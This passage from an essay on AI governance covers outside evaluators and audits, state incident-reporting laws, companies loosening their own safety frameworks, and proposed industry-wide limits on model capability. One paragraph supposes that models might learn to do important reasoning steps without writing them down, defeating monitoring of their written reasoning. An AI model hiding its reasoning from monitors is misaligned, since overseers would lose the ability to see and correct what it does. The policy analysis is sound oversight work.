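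The new assessors do not offer such an employee a private conversation. NPR reports that if someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion. Von Arx wants free access to employees because, she says, they help an evaluator find its blind spots. An evaluator could keep some of that benefit without endangering trade secrets if staff could speak to it in confidence and it were allowed to publish only what it had confirmed. Apollo already accepts a similar rule for its reports.

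### Inquiries and audits

Israel's government appointed the Agranat Commission within weeks of the 1973 attack but has not moved as quickly since the attack of 2023. Governments and companies investigate themselves when they feel they must. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August 2026. METR worked faster than the Agranat Commission, but OpenAI could have chosen not to invite anyone.

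State laws have begun to remove some of that freedom. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Both laws depend on the company to notice an incident and classify it correctly. An outside inquiry can look for incidents that the company missed or misclassified.

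Auditors look for problems before an incident occurs. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and the White House has since said that six companies will hire auditors by the end of December. The accord is voluntary, but an Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of large developers. The first of these are not due until 2028. If METR's trend continues, the time horizon will grow more than tenfold before then.

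An auditor also needs a standard. If that standard is the company's own safety framework, the company can pass either by following the framework or by rewriting it before the audit.

### Promises that a company can take back

AI companies should revise their safety frameworks when they learn something new, because these frameworks are planning documents. Google DeepMind did this in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people harmfully, a danger that earlier versions had not covered. It would have been a mistake to wait for a law before adding it.

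Other revisions eased the demands on the company that wrote them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next class of models so that it no longer covered some kinds of insider threat, about a week before releasing the first model it applied the standard to. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that one company's pause would not make the world safer if less careful companies carried on.

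There were reasons for these changes. Guarding against a determined insider is very hard, and Anthropic paired the 2026 revision with regular risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed. But Moltke also had reasons for dropping the eastern deployment. The timing of such a change can help explain it. A company that loosens a rule years before it applies has probably changed its mind about the danger. If it does so a week before, the burden of complying is the likelier explanation, although a test that makes people look closely at a rule can also reveal a real fault in it.

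Competition makes the second kind of revision hard to resist. Suppose that pausing would cost a company 10 in lost business and prevent expected harm of 100 to the world, of which the company would bear 5. The company would lose by pausing, so it will find a reason to amend its promise. If every rival had to pause at the same time, no customers would leave and the pause would cost the company only 3. It would then gain by pausing, even without unusual virtue. This is the strongest case for binding rules, and Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, made in February 2026, supports it. As with Cold War threats, a promise is also more effective when it is hard to withdraw, provided that others know about it and can see whether the company keeps it.

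Laws can keep AI plans open to correction only if they are strong enough to change what companies do. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue and fines them up to one million dollars for a first violation. Even for the smallest of these companies, that is less than a day's revenue. Gyges argues for state regulators whom a company cannot dismiss. METR's November report led some people to call for a new law against letting AI build its own successors without human direction.

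The argument for flexible rules is that a legislature may lock in the wrong requirement. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold was sensible in 2025, but better training methods will make it less meaningful. The law's drafters expected this and told a state department to recommend new definitions every year from 2027. The statute therefore sets dates for reviewing one of its own assumptions, though only once a year. A rigid law could also preserve a safeguard that has stopped working. For instance, a company required by law to monitor its models' written reasoning might keep doing so after the models had learned to do the important steps without writing them down.

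The two cases conflict less if a framework treats tightening and loosening differently. A company could tighten a rule immediately. To loosen one, it would have to publish its reasons and an outside evaluator's opinion, then wait three months. The time horizon would grow 1.8-fold during the wait, so a useless rule would hold the company back significantly. But employees, rivals and regulators would learn of the change while they could still object. The delay would not stop a company that was set on the change, and only a law could force a company to wait.

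### A limit for every developer

In late 2026 the two leading American developers discussed limits that would bind them both. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a ceiling for their models and measure it by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text and would be taken before the later stages of training (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the probability the model gave to the correct next fragment typically rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

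Under Pachocki's plan, no developer would pass the first limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. A week later Altman and Brockman proposed such limits on OpenAI's behalf in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each step upwards would require safeguards first. This applies a dated assumption with a trigger to a whole industry, and it would deal with the competitive problem because nobody would have to stop alone. But neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to check the figures, and each company would score itself on its own private code.

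Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve. He objected that the scores are not comparable because every company uses its own text, and that a ceiling on this one stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning afterwards, which Anthropic thinks "may be a more dangerous path". His best evidence is that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, because o1 gained its advantage later in training. Kaplan also raised outside checks that OpenAI's essays leave out, including evaluators inside the companies.

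An independent body could meet the first objection by keeping one secret set of text and testing every company's models on it. The second is harder to meet. After the naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships, navies competed to build cruisers just small enough to escape the limit. A ceiling on AI would need several measures, and the parties would have to change them as companies found ways around them. But if the measures were easy to change, the ceiling would have the same weakness as the safety frameworks.

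The 1922 treaty dealt with this by letting a government leave after two years' public notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the other navies had until the end of 1936 to prepare. On METR's trend, the time horizon would grow a hundredfold in two years, so a notice period for AI would have to be a few months. That would still give governments and rival developers some time to respond before a company passed a limit it had accepted.
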